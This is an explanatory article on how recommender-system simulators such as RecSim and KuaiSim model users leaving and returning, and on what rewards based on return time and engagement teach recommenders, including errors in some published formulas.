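# How recommender simulators model users leaving and returning, and what retention rewards teach

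## Sessions, return time, habit and satisfaction

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of videos, products or posts, the few that a person sees next. The companies that run these systems want people to come back, and in 2023 researchers at the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou published a method that trains the recommender by scoring it on how soon each user returns. Much of the training and testing in this field uses simulated users. A simulator is a program that takes the recommender's suggestions and generates the clicks, exits and returns a person might have produced. Its designers have to decide why people leave and return, and a recommender trained on the simulator learns from those decisions.

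### Why platforms simulate their users

Companies usually compare two recommenders with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the new system or the old one and compare the results. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that these tests cost money, take time, and can make the product worse for the people in them. Detecting a small effect can require millions of users and several weeks, according to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025). Systems that learn by trial and error also start out bad. *KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that an untrained recommender annoys real users and so spoils the data it needs to improve.

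Old logs are a cheap source of data, but they record only what people did with the items the old recommender showed them. If someone closed the app after a fourth cooking video, the log can't show whether they would have stayed for a football clip. This gap is one reason Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) give in *RECSIM* for building RecSim, Google's toolkit for simulating users, in which a session can end when a time budget runs out. They are not aiming for a "perfect" simulator and do not expect anyone to deploy a policy learned in one. KuaiSim, which Zhao and colleagues fitted to Kuaishou's logs, is meant to be closer to the real platform and has separate modules for leaving and returning. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to simulate the user. All of these programs depend on what *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) calls "assumptions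 about user behavior", and the ones that matter here are about users returning.

### From opening the app to coming back

A session is one visit to an app, from opening it to closing it, and it can include several requests for recommendations. Suppose a woman opens a short-video app on the tram at 8:00. The app sends a request, and the recommender returns a list of six videos, as in the Kuaishou system that Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. She watches two, likes one and swipes past the rest. The app sends more requests at 8:04 and 8:09, and she closes it at 8:12 when she reaches her stop.

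After every list, a simulator has to generate the immediate feedback (clicks, likes, watch time) and a leave signal, which is 0 if the user carries on and 1 if she exits. If the simulator covers more than one session, it also has to generate a return time when the user leaves, which is the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. If the woman opens the app again at 19:09, her return time is eleven hours.

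Session data are often coarse. Zhao and colleagues treat each calendar day in their log as one session, so someone who opens the app five times on Monday and once on Tuesday has two sessions and a return time of one day. This merges visits made on the same day and discards the time between them. It also hides any routine of checking the phone every half hour, which is the kind of behaviour most relevant to habit.

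Ending a session, staying away and leaving for good are different events. The woman who closed the app at 8:12 ended a session, perhaps only because the tram stopped. Her return time is the eleven hours she stayed away. Churn is permanent departure, and nobody can observe it as it happens. After twenty days without activity, the log looks the same for a user who will be back tomorrow and one who has deleted the app. Analysts therefore have to pick a cutoff and count everyone who stays away longer as lost.

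Cai and colleagues measure a session's return time when the next session starts, so a user who never comes back has no return time after their last session. If the least contented users, who used to come back every two weeks, give up entirely, the average observed return time falls and the platform appears to have improved.

### Learning from returns

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the largest total reward. The *state* is the information the program has when it acts; at Kuaishou this includes the user's profile, recent behaviour and the candidate videos. The *action* is what the program does, and the *reward* is a number it receives afterwards. The *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

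In the system of Cai and colleagues the action is not a choice of video. Other models have already predicted, for every candidate, how much the user will watch, whether she will like it, and so on. The policy sets the weights for adding those predictions up. Take two videos and two predictions, with invented numbers:

| | Predicted watching | Predicted liking | Score with weights 2 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 2 |
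|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Video B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The first pair of weights ranks A highest, and the second ranks B highest. Learning a policy means learning which weights to use for each user at each moment.

Cai and colleagues use two kinds of reward. The immediate reward of a request is the watch time in seconds plus the number of interactions such as likes and comments. The other is the return time, which counts as a penalty because shorter is better. Return time is much harder to learn from because it arrives hours or days late, as one number for a whole session, and also varies with weekends and news events unrelated to the videos. Researchers at the image-sharing platform Pinterest describe the same problem in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), where they call records of return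 "sparse, delayed, and only partially attributable to any recommendation".

Since rewards arrive at different times, the designer must say how much later ones count. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, does this. The policy maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further on counts for about 35% of its face value. With γ = 0 only the next reward matters.

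*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another reading of the same formula, in which every step has a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops for good and no reward follows. This is a poor model of churn because the chance is the same for every user and nothing the recommender shows can change it. The effect of a permanent stop also depends on the sign of the reward. A policy that collects clicks loses future reward, but one that minimizes a sum of return times has nothing more added to that sum, so losing a user counts in its favor unless the designer adds a penalty.

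The *critic* is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given state. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the common arrangement in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their value. Training adjusts the critic so that its estimate for the present state moves closer to the next reward plus γ times its estimate for the following state.

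A trained critic forecasts when a user will return from the first minutes of a session, so the recommender can adjust without waiting for the actual return. If lists with many cliffhangers have been followed by earlier returns, the critic forecasts shorter return times for such lists, and the policy shifts its weights towards them. The forecast is the same whether those users came back because they enjoyed the cliffhangers or because the unresolved endings bothered them.

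### Counting returns

Retention is the share of users who come back within a stated period. Cai and colleagues use the next day, as is common. If 1,000 people use the app on Monday and 600 of them use it on Tuesday, next-day retention is 60%. Seven-day retention can mean either the share who visit on the seventh day or the share who visit at any time in the seven days. Cai and colleagues report a figure for the 7th day without saying which they mean. If each user had an independent 50% chance of visiting on any day, seven-day retention would be 50% under the first definition and 99% under the second.

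Daily active users (DAU) is the number of different people who use the app on a given day. (Zhao and colleagues expand the abbreviation as "daily average users".) DAU can grow because new people arrive or because existing users come on more days. If someone who already visits every day starts opening the app ten times a day instead of twice, her return times, measured in hours, fall sharply, but DAU doesn't change. A recommender can therefore shorten return times by making daily users check more often, without affecting next-day retention or DAU.

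Simulators need a rule for drawing return times, and Zhao and colleagues use the geometric distribution, which fits the gaps they found in Kuaishou's data. It describes waiting for a success when every day brings the same chance p. The probability that the user comes back on exactly day d is

P(d) = (1 − p)^(d−1) · p

If the daily return probability p is 50%, half of all returns happen on day one, a quarter on day two, and an eighth on day three. The mean return time m is 1/p, which is two days here. Every wait lasts at least one day, and with probability 1 − p the user does not return that day and the wait starts over, so m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

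For a single user, then, next-day retention and mean return time give the same information. Raising p from 50% to 60% reduces the mean from 2 days to about 1.7. This does not hold for averages over users with different values of p. If half the users have p = 90% and the other half p = 10%, average next-day retention is still 50%, but the average of their mean return times is about 5.6 days.

The geometric distribution is also memoryless, so a user who has been away for nine days is exactly as likely to return tomorrow as one who left this morning. Every user eventually returns as long as p is above zero, so a plain geometric rule can't model churn. It also doesn't account for recurring occasions for a visit, such as a Monday-morning commute.

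### Satisfaction and habitual return

Satisfaction is how good the user judges the experience to have been, and the direct way to measure it is to ask. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire at Kuaishou that asked "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offered the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. It appeared on about 0.5% of video views, and users clicked on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, which leaves less than one answer per 10,000 views. It also appeared only after seven seconds or half the video, so it missed videos that people rejected at once. Because answers are so rare, most designers of recommenders and simulators use a formula based on clicks and watch time as a substitute for satisfaction. This has some basis, since Li and colleagues found that watching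 and liking were above a user's average on videos the user called satisfying and below it on the others. But those answers are about single videos, and a person can enjoy nearly every video in a session and still regret the time spent.

Retention has also become a stand-in for satisfaction. Cai and colleagues write that it "reflects user satisfaction", and *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), from Pinterest, says that revisiting "often signals user satisfaction". Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* that people may also come back out of habit, compulsion or lack of an alternative.

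Psychologists use "habit" in a narrower sense than frequent behavior. *Habits and the electronic herd* (Anderson and Wood, 2020) describes it as a learned association between a cue and a response. When a person repeats a rewarded action in the same circumstances, those circumstances (a message alert, a bus ride, boredom) eventually bring the action to mind automatically. Rewards build the habit, which can then persist after they stop. Habitual return means coming back in response to such a cue, whatever the value of recent visits.

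Habit can keep people consuming something even when they like it less. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The pull of the past*, gave cinema visitors popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old. Everyone, including habitual popcorn eaters, liked the stale popcorn less. Visitors with weak habits ate much less of it. For those with strong habits, the drop was about a third as large and too small to distinguish from chance; they ate roughly 63% of the box either way. When the researchers moved the experiment to a meeting room with music videos, without the cinema to cue the habit, strong-habit participants also ate less of the stale popcorn.

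The evidence on habitual app use is mixed. In surveys of Twitter and Facebook users, Anderson and Wood found correlations of 0.46 and 0.50 between how often people posted and how automatic posting felt. They conclude that frequent use is largely habitual. That reading is generous, because correlations of that size leave most of the variation unexplained. *Quantifying digital habits* (2025) followed 6,816 people across six platforms and found only weak correlations (0.28 to 0.32) between self-reported habit and tracked use. Past sessions and hours predicted future use far better than the questionnaire did. A platform can therefore forecast return quite well from its logs alone, without learning whether users come back out of habit or enjoyment.

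How soon users return to an app can be a poor guide to how satisfied they are. A man with a dripping tap opens a video app, finds a clear five-minute repair video, fixes the tap and does not open the app again for a month. His return time is very long, even though he is thoroughly satisfied. A student swipes through a few clips she does not care for whenever she waits for a lift, then puts her phone away mildly annoyed. She would like to stop, but her return time is short because she opens the app again at the next lift.

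A reward based on return times favours the student. What a recommender can learn to do about her depends on the simulator. In KuaiSim, for instance, a higher immediate reward raises the chance of a next-day return, so a click the user regrets counts as much towards her return as one she is glad of. A simulator with no variable for habit cannot teach a recommender to build habits, but the designer also cannot use it to check before launch whether a policy will build them in real people. For each mechanism, we should therefore ask which ways of bringing users back the simulator allows a recommender to learn when the reward is return.

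## RecSim: session length set by a time budget

One RecSim environment ends a session when a time budget runs out. Items that satisfy the user run the budget down more slowly, so a better recommender gets a longer session. KuaiSim later used a patience variable for a similar purpose.

### Four models and a loop

A RecSim environment has four parts. The user model creates a user with features such as interests, satisfaction and a time budget. The document model creates the items to recommend, such as videos, songs or articles, each with a topic, a length and a quality. The choice model determines which item on a list the user picks, if any. The transition model then changes the user's features. An interest may grow, satisfaction may fall, and the budget shrinks.

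In each round, the recommender receives a set of candidate items and any user features the designer lets it see, and returns a list. The choice model selects an item from the list, the transition model updates the user's state, and the recommender receives the user's response before the next round. Many of the interesting features stay hidden, as they would on a real platform. Ie and colleagues give the example of a listener who turns off a recommended song, perhaps because she disliked it or perhaps because someone rang her doorbell.

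### The SlateQ environment

The budget rule comes from Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. They needed simulated users to test SlateQ, a reinforcement learning method for recommending several items at once (a "slate"). Ten candidates and three slots already give 120 possible slates, so a learner that treats each slate as a separate action has many actions to try. SlateQ instead learns a long-term value for each item and computes a slate's value as the sum of its items' values, each weighted by the probability that the user picks that item.

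The environment has 20 topics. The simulator randomly draws each user's interest in every topic, between −1 (completely uninterested) and 1 (fully interested), and these 20 numbers form the user's interest vector. RecSim allows an item to mix topics. The user's interest in such an item is the dot product of the two sets of numbers, which multiplies the item's share of each topic by the user's interest in that topic and adds up the results. In the experiments every item has a single topic, so the user's interest in an item is their interest in its topic.

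Each item also has a quality, which is the same for every user. Average quality is between −3 and 0 for fourteen topics and between 0 and 3 for the other six, and individual items vary around their topic's average. Users see an item's topic before they pick it but learn its quality only afterwards. The recommender sees the topic, the quality and the user's interest vector, but not the budget.

The user's choice therefore depends only on interest. The choice model gives each item a weight that grows with interest, and the probability of picking an item is proportional to its weight. "Nothing" is always a fourth option beside the three items. Suppose the weight is e raised to the power of the interest, and "nothing" has a weight of 1. If the three items have interests of 1, 0 and −1, the user picks them with probabilities of 53%, 20% and 7%, and picks nothing the remaining 20% of the time.

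After the user has consumed an item, the simulator computes her satisfaction S from her interest I and the item's quality Q:

S = (1 − α) · I + α · Q

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much quality counts toward satisfaction. Ie and colleagues chose α = 1, which they call an extreme value, so in their experiments satisfaction equals quality. A user with no interest in chess who picks a well-made chess video is as satisfied as a chess player would be.

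Consuming an item also changes the user's interest in its topic, I, which moves up or down by 0.3 · |I| · (1 − |I|). The probability of a move up is (I + 1)/2, so an interest of 0.5 rises to 0.575 three times out of four and otherwise falls to 0.425. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would shrink positive interests and contradicts the description next to it.) Quality doesn't affect this step, so a run of poor football clips is as likely to strengthen a fan's interest in football as a run of good ones. This is the closest the environment comes to habit, but no cue triggers the behavior, and the strengthened interest disappears with the user at the end of the session.

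### The budget rule

Each user starts with a budget B. Consuming an item of length L takes L away from the budget, less a bonus b that grows with satisfaction. If every item earns the same bonus and the user picks something from every list, the number of items N and the total time watched T are

N = B / (L − b)

T = N · L = B · L / (L − b)

Take a budget of 60 minutes and videos of 4 minutes each:

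| Bonus per video | Cost to the budget | Videos watched | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 120 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 240 |

A user with a one-hour budget can watch for four hours if the simulator, after applying the bonus, deducts only one minute for each four-minute video. As the bonus approaches the length of the video, the session grows without limit, so the budget does not cap viewing time. It is closer to a measure of the user's willingness to continue, which disappointing items reduce quickly.

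The table also shows that each one-point increase in the bonus adds more time than the last. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds 20 minutes, from 1 to 2 adds 40, and from 2 to 3 adds 120. If the reward is total watching time, a recommender gets six times as much additional reward from raising a user's bonus from 2 to 3 as from raising it from 0 to 1.

*Time-Constrained Recommendations* (2025), a paper on online shopping, uses "budget" in its ordinary sense. The user has a finite amount of time, and the recommender must get as much engagement as it can within that limit. This version better fits the woman on the tram, who closed her app at 8:12 because she had reached her stop. Under RecSim's rule, a few excellent videos at 8:10 would have kept her watching past the stop.

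In the SlateQ experiments the budget is 200 units of time, every item is 4 units long, and the bonus is

b = (0.9 / 3.4) · L · S

which comes to about 1.06 · S. At a satisfaction of 3.4 the bonus would be 90% of the item's length. An item of quality 0 earns no bonus, so a user who gets only such items consumes 50 of them in 200 units of time. With quality 1 throughout, the session lasts 272 units, and with quality 3 about 970. Satisfaction can also be negative, and then the "bonus" is an extra charge. An item of quality −3 costs 7.2 units for 4 units of watching, and the user leaves after about 28 items.

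Ie and colleagues specify that the bonus is smaller than the item's length, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. An item with a quality above about 3.8 would add to the budget, and a user who received only such items would never leave. The best topic has an average quality of 3, but individual items vary around that average and can exceed 3.8, so a designer who copies the formula should also set an upper limit on the bonus.

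### What the rule teaches a recommender

A list the user ignores costs 0.5 units and yields no watching. The recommender therefore has two ways to get more out of a budget: it can show items that people pick more often, or items that cost less once picked. If a user picks something from a share p of the lists, she ignores (1 − p)/p lists for every item she consumes, and each consumed item costs the budget

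4 − 1.06 · Q + 0.5 · (1 − p)/p

If quality is 0 and the user picks from every list, each pick uses 4 units of the time budget. If quality is 1 and the user picks from only one list in three, each pick uses 3.94 units, including the time spent on the skipped lists. One point of quality therefore makes up for losing two thirds of the clicks, as long as the reward is watch time over the whole session. A recommender trained here learns to avoid clickbait, meaning items that people readily pick and then find disappointing, because the designers assumed that disappointment shortens visits. Real users may not behave this way, and the student who swipes through clips she does not care for would be a counterexample.

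The choice of reward still matters. A user who ignores every list stays for 400 requests before her time budget runs out, whereas a user who gets only items of quality 3 stays for about 243. RecSim logs both episode length and total reward, and a designer who judged success by the number of requests would prefer the recommender that nobody clicks on.

Ie and colleagues compared several policies, each on 5,000 simulated users. Every session eventually ends, so they set the discount factor to 1, which counts late engagement in full. Random lists earned an average total reward of 159.2 per session, a policy based only on immediate reward earned 166.3, and the best version of SlateQ earned 174.6. If the reward is in units of watching time, which fits these figures, users consumed about 44 items per session under the best policy, compared with 40 under random lists.

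Average quality rose from −0.59 with random lists to −0.31 with the best policy. It stayed below zero because most topics in the environment are poor. If all 20 are equally common, the average item has a quality of −0.6. Even under the best policy, the typical item used up slightly more of the time budget than its length. The results therefore hardly reached the steep part of the curve, where a little more appeal adds hours to a session.

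The researchers also compared a conventional learner, trained to treat each list as one action, with a simple version of SlateQ. The conventional learner recommended items of higher average quality (−0.51 against −0.53), and because satisfaction equals quality when α = 1, it satisfied users slightly more per item. It still received less reward (164.2 against 170.7) because it gave too little weight to users' interests. The reward was engagement, and satisfaction counted only to the extent that it made the budget last.

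Ie and colleagues also checked whether SlateQ depends on their assumptions about clicking. They trained it as before, then tested it on users who read down the list and lose attention at each position. The gains shrank, but the best version still beat the policy based on immediate reward, by 167.6 to 163.6. However, users left by the same budget rule in every experiment, so we can't tell from the results how a policy would perform with people who leave for other reasons, such as an interruption or the boredom with repeated content that other simulators include.

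The rule also cannot represent a person who leaves because he got what he came for. The man with the dripping tap watched one clear repair video and closed the app, satisfied. In the SlateQ environment, his satisfaction would have added a large bonus to his time budget and kept him watching.

### Chocolate and kale

In the SlateQ environment, the user's satisfaction with each item affects the budget once and doesn't carry over as a lasting opinion of the service. A second RecSim environment does model a lasting opinion. It derives from *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019), in which Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues divide items into "chocolate", which is immediately engaging but lowers satisfaction over time, and "kale", which is less engaging but raises it. They were interested in effects that build up slowly, and they cite Hohnhold and colleagues, who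 found in 2015 that the quality and number of advertisements changed, over a period of months, how readily users clicked.

The simulator keeps a running score p of what the user has consumed. Each item first shrinks the old score by a factor β and then adds 1 for kale or subtracts 1 for chocolate. Satisfaction s follows from the score:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp))

This formula turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a score of zero. The constant τ sets how strongly the score affects satisfaction. Average engagement with an item is s times the item's fixed appeal. In the main experiment, β is 0.9 and τ is 0.25. The appeal is 8 for chocolate and 2 for kale, so at any given moment chocolate brings, on average, four times the engagement of kale.

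It is easy to work out where a fixed pattern of recommendations leads in the long run with these values, if one ignores the random noise:

| Repeating pattern | Average satisfaction | Average engagement per item |
|---|---|---|
| Kale only | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| Three kale, one chocolate | 0.78 | 2.77 |
| Two kale, one chocolate | 0.70 | 2.86 |
| One kale, one chocolate | 0.50 | 2.60 |
| Chocolate only | 0.08 | 0.61 |

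The usual lesson from this environment is that a recommender gets poor results if it serves only chocolate. The pattern that produces the most engagement also leaves satisfaction well below its maximum. Mladenov and colleagues found that the learned values favor kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate when it is above a certain level. The recommender builds up satisfaction with kale, then uses it to get more engagement from chocolate. Because engagement is the only reward, nothing in the training favors leaving the user more satisfied than engagement requires.

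Learning even this much is hard because the recommender cannot observe satisfaction directly and a single item barely changes it. The long-term values of chocolate and kale are close at every level of satisfaction. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the recommender's estimate of satisfaction, the two values became almost indistinguishable over most of the range. They then had the recommender repeat each choice three or five times in a row, so that the small differences added up enough for the learner to detect. In some settings this almost doubled performance.

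RecSim's tutorial *Developing an Environment* (2019) turns the model into a program. Items range from pure chocolate (0) to pure kale (1). Users are more likely to click on items nearer the chocolate end, and about 2.7 times as likely to click on pure chocolate as on pure kale. Each user also has a time budget, which falls by 1 for every item consumed. A session therefore has a fixed number of items, and satisfaction affects only how long the user engages with each one.

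This program is worth checking before reuse, because the code contradicts the formulas printed above it. In the code, items at the kale end lower satisfaction and produce the high engagement intended for chocolate, but the click rule still favors the chocolate end. As a result, simulated users prefer to click on the items that are good for them, which removes part of the conflict the scenario is meant to create.

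### When the session is over

The main loop in the overview tutorial for RecSim (2019) creates a user, runs until the session ends, and then creates another user. An episode, the period over which a recommender collects its reward, therefore covers one visit by one person. The simulator never generates a return time, so no user comes back, however satisfied they were when they left. A recommender trained in these environments can learn to prolong a visit but not to bring users back, whether by satisfying them or by making visits part of their routine.

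That limit comes from the environments supplied with RecSim, and a designer could remove it. Ie and colleagues list visit frequency, along with session length and time budget, among the features a user model may include. An episode ends when it is long enough or when the user reaches a final state, so a designer could model a user who leaves and returns several times within one episode. The designer would have to supply the rule that links the quality of one visit to the timing of the next, because RecSim has no default for it.

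RecSim's developers acknowledged that the supplied models are simple and included them mainly as illustrations. They wrote that "we do not advocate the use of these as benchmarks", except for researchers studying the specific phenomenon a model represents. Others have still used them as test beds. *FedSlate* (2024), for example, tests a new recommendation algorithm on the chocolate and kale model and describes the goal as maximizing both satisfaction and engagement over the long term. The table above shows that these two goals diverge when engagement is the reward, as it is in the original model.

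When Ie and colleagues took SlateQ from the simulator to YouTube, they did count later visits. For three weeks they gave a small share of users a version that estimated each video's effect on engagement over a period of days, trained on pairs of consecutive visits to the home page. Engagement at a later visit counted for less the longer the gap, by a factor of

γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

where t₁ and t₂ are the times of the two visits and c sets the time scale. If γ were 0.9 and c one day, a minute watched the next day would count for 90% of its value and a minute watched a week later for 48%. A user who comes back sooner therefore adds more to the score, whatever the reason for her return. Users of the new version spent more time engaged per session than users of the existing system, which optimized immediate engagement. The researchers reported this gain in engagement without a separate measure of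 satisfaction, so the test could not show whether people were also more satisfied.

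## KuaiSim's leave and return modules

Unlike RecSim's supplied environments, KuaiSim simulates users returning after they leave. When a simulated user ends a session, the program draws the number of days until the next one, and the same user comes back with a longer history. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm has three modules: one generates clicks and other responses to a list of videos, one determines whether the user leaves, and one draws the return time. They trained the first module on records of real users, but they assumed the rule for leaving and the size of a good list's effect on return.

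### The KuaiRand data

Zhao and colleagues built the simulator on KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Kuaishou app. To record reactions to videos the recommender had not chosen, the people who collected KuaiRand altered some of the lists it prepared for real users. For each list, there was a fixed probability that their system would replace one randomly selected video with another from a pool of 7,583. Zhao and colleagues count 1,186,059 such replacements.

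The experiment began with more than 200,000 users, but the dataset keeps only the 27,285 who saw at least ten random videos. Someone who opened the app twice is unlikely to have seen ten, so this filter favors frequent users. Nearly all the remaining users had registered more than two years earlier, and most belong to the category "full active". KuaiSim therefore imitates the return times of established users, many of whom presumably had firm routines. People who were giving up on the app are probably rare in the data.

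After further filtering, the version used for KuaiSim has 27,077 users, 7,551 videos and about 1.4 million interactions. Zhao and colleagues count each calendar day as a session, so leaving in this simulator means stopping for the day. The data contain 246,738 sessions, or about nine per user, with about six recorded interactions each.

The researchers also adapted KuaiSim to MovieLens 1M, a dataset of film ratings. They treat a rating above 3 as a "like" and any other rating as a "hate". The average session in this version has 60 ratings. Nobody watches 60 films in a day, so a session here is a day on which a user entered ratings, rather than a day of watching films.

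### How a simulated user responds to a list

A simulation starts with a real person's profile and viewing history from the log. A neural network condenses them into a set of numbers, which Zhao and colleagues treat as the user's true state. The recommender receives the profile and history but not this state.

A second network uses the state to compute how strongly this user responds to a video's features. This gives a probability for each kind of response, such as a click, a long view, a like or a "hate" (a mark of dislike). The program subtracts a penalty when the videos on a list resemble one another, on the assumption that people want variety. It then draws the simulated responses at random from these probabilities. The researchers trained the networks so that the predicted probabilities fitted the responses in the log as closely as possible.

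The immediate reward for a video adds 1 for each of six positive responses (click, long view, like, comment, follow and forward) and subtracts 1 for a "hate", so it ranges from −1 to 6. The reward for a list is the average over its videos.

In practice, this reward consists almost entirely of clicks and long views, as the appendix's figures on co-occurring responses show. Of the videos that users clicked, they watched 72% at length, liked 3.4%, commented on 0.5%, forwarded about 0.2%, and followed the creator in about 0.2% of cases. With equal weights, clicks and long views supply about 98% of the reward that clicked videos earn. A recommender can therefore raise the immediate reward substantially only by getting more clicks and long views, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as representing the user's satisfaction with the list.

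Dislike has little influence. Users marked only about one in 2,000 clicked videos as hated. Of the videos they marked as hated, they had clicked 45% and watched 25% at length. A video that a user clicks, watches at length and then marks as hated earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as one the user clicks and quickly leaves.

The simulated users may also be too similar. Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, inspected the simulator before using it and found that clicks varied little between users, while likes depended more on individual preferences. Results from Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the users are too similar. They counted the different videos that each of five trained recommenders showed to a batch of 64 simulated users, and the counts ranged from 21 to 36. Every list had at least five videos, so each recommender filled at least 320 places with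 these few videos. The method with the highest reward showed the most videos, but that was still only 36 of the 7,551 available. A recommender can apparently do well in KuaiSim by finding a few videos that almost everyone clicks.

### The temper rule

Each simulated user starts a session with an amount of patience, which Zhao and colleagues call "temper", and leaves when it falls to 1. The starting value equals the maximum number of requests in a session, and the researchers tried values from 5 to 30.

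The published description is inconsistent about what uses temper up. In the text, the researchers assume that "less satisfactory recommendations make users lose their temper faster". Algorithm 1 has the opposite effect, because it subtracts the immediate reward from temper:

new temper = old temper − immediate reward

Taken literally, this means a list full of popular videos reduces the user's patience, a list she ignores leaves it unchanged, and a list she hates restores it. The appendix adds a "rate of temper decrease" of 1 but doesn't explain how it combines with the reward. *Online simulator for RL-based recommendation*, the guide to the released code, explains how to train the modules but doesn't state the temper rule.

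The benchmark results show that sessions get longer as the reward rises, although the printed formula implies they would get shorter, whatever the starting temper. Zhao and colleagues trained recommenders with five reinforcement learning methods and reported the average reward per request and the average number of requests before the user left.

The averages also fit one particular rule closely. Suppose a user starts with a temper of 20 and each request costs 2 minus the reward. She leaves after losing 19 points, so the expected number of requests is roughly

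19 / (2 − r) + 0.5

where r is the average reward. The extra half accounts for the last request, which usually takes temper somewhat below the threshold. The table compares this rule with the printed one, ignoring any maximum session length.

| Training method | Average reward | Requests reported | Requests if each costs 2 − r | Requests if each costs r (as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.595 | 14.02 | 14.0 | 32.4 |
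| SA2C | 0.625 | 14.34 | 14.3 | 30.9 |
| TD3 | 0.648 | 14.63 | 14.5 | 29.8 |
| DDPG | 0.684 | 14.89 | 14.9 | 28.3 |
| HAC | 0.690 | 14.98 | 15.0 | 28.1 |

The same calculation comes within about 0.1 requests of the nine other averages that Zhao and colleagues report, including those for film ratings. It would also explain the "rate" of 1 in the appendix, since 2 − r is a fixed deduction of 1 plus a further 1 − r. The exact form is inferred from averages, but the direction is almost certain. Anyone rebuilding KuaiSim from the paper should not copy the printed line.

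Related simulators work as the text describes. *Exploration and Regularization of the Latent Action Space in Recommendation* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives each user a temper budget that falls with every list, and falls faster when the list is worse, with a limit of 20 requests. *UOEP* (2024) describes the same design. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) still end sessions this way in *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process*, though they say how to build a more realistic user is an open question.

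If each request lowers temper by 2 − r, temper works much like RecSim's time budget. A user who ignores everything leaves after ten requests, and one whose lists earn a reward of 1 per request stays about twice as long. As the reward approaches 2, the drop in temper approaches zero and only the maximum session length ends the visit. As in RecSim, sessions never end because of events outside the app, such as a tram reaching the user's stop.

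The two rules treat clickbait differently, however. In the SlateQ environment, clickbait uses up extra budget because its quality is low. KuaiSim has no separate quality variable, so a click adds to the reward and lengthens the session even if the user regrets it. The long-view signal reduces this effect, since a click on a video the user abandons after three seconds adds 1 to the reward instead of 2. But a disappointing video still does more to keep her in the session than one she scrolls past.

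Si and Wei replaced the rule with a simpler one. In their version, a user loses 2 points of patience if she responds positively to none of the videos on a list, and fewer if she responds positively to at least one. They tested 1 and 0.4 for the smaller loss. At 0.4, several recommenders reached the longest possible session of 48 requests on MovieLens, which implies a starting patience of 20. A user who never responded positively would leave after ten requests. Because one positive response has the same effect as ten, a recommender can keep a user in the session by including one video she will respond to on every list, whatever the other videos are.

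### The return rule

When the leave signal is 1, the third module computes the probability p that the user comes back the next day. It adds three terms:

p = personal bias + λ₁ · immediate reward + λ₂ · global bias

A neural network computes the personal bias from the user's state, to reflect that some people open the app daily and others rarely. The global bias is a constant for all users, which Zhao and colleagues tuned so that the simulated return times match the distribution in the log. They set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 0.75. The value of λ₁ matters because it determines how strongly a good list brings people back, while λ₂ only multiplies another constant, so its value means little by itself.

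The module then draws the return time from the geometric distribution with this p, so the mean is 1/p days. Suppose the personal and global terms add up to 0.4. A reward of 0.2 gives p = 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5 and a mean return time of 2 days. If the recommender raises the reward to 0.4, p becomes 0.6 and the mean falls to 1.67 days. For a less active user, whose other terms add up to only 0.1, the same improvement matters more:

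| Immediate reward | Mean return time if the other terms sum to 0.4 | Mean return time if they sum to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 days | 10 days |
| 0.2 | 2 days | 5 days |
| 0.4 | 1.67 days | 3.33 days |
| 0.6 | 1.43 days | 2.5 days |

Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.4 shortens the active user's return time by a third of a day and the other user's by one and two-thirds days. A recommender that minimizes average return time can therefore reduce it most by raising the reward for people who seldom visit. The simulator assumes that the same reward adds the same amount to p for them as for regular users. But someone who opens the app once a fortnight, when a friend sends her a link, may not respond to better lists at all.

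The formula does not keep p between 0 and 1. The maximum reward of 6 would add 3 to p. Rewards in the session experiments averaged between 0.6 and 0.7, which adds only about 0.3. In another benchmark, where each list counts separately, they averaged more than 2, so the reward term alone would exceed 1. An implementation must therefore limit p, but Zhao and colleagues do not give the limit. Once p reaches it, better lists no longer affect return.

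### What counts towards return

In the printed algorithm, the reward term uses only the request after which the user leaves. Suppose a user's other terms sum to 0.4. If she gets fourteen excellent lists and leaves after a poor one with a reward of 0.1, her next-day return probability is 45% and her mean return time is 2.2 days. If she gets fourteen poor lists and leaves after an excellent one with a reward of 0.9, the probability is 85% and the mean is 1.2 days. She therefore returns later, on average, after the far better visit.

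A recommender trained on return time could exploit this by saving its most clickable videos for late in the session. It can't observe the user's temper to determine which request will be the last, but it can count requests, and sessions in the benchmark average about fifteen. To make the whole session affect return time, a designer could replace the last reward with the session's average reward.

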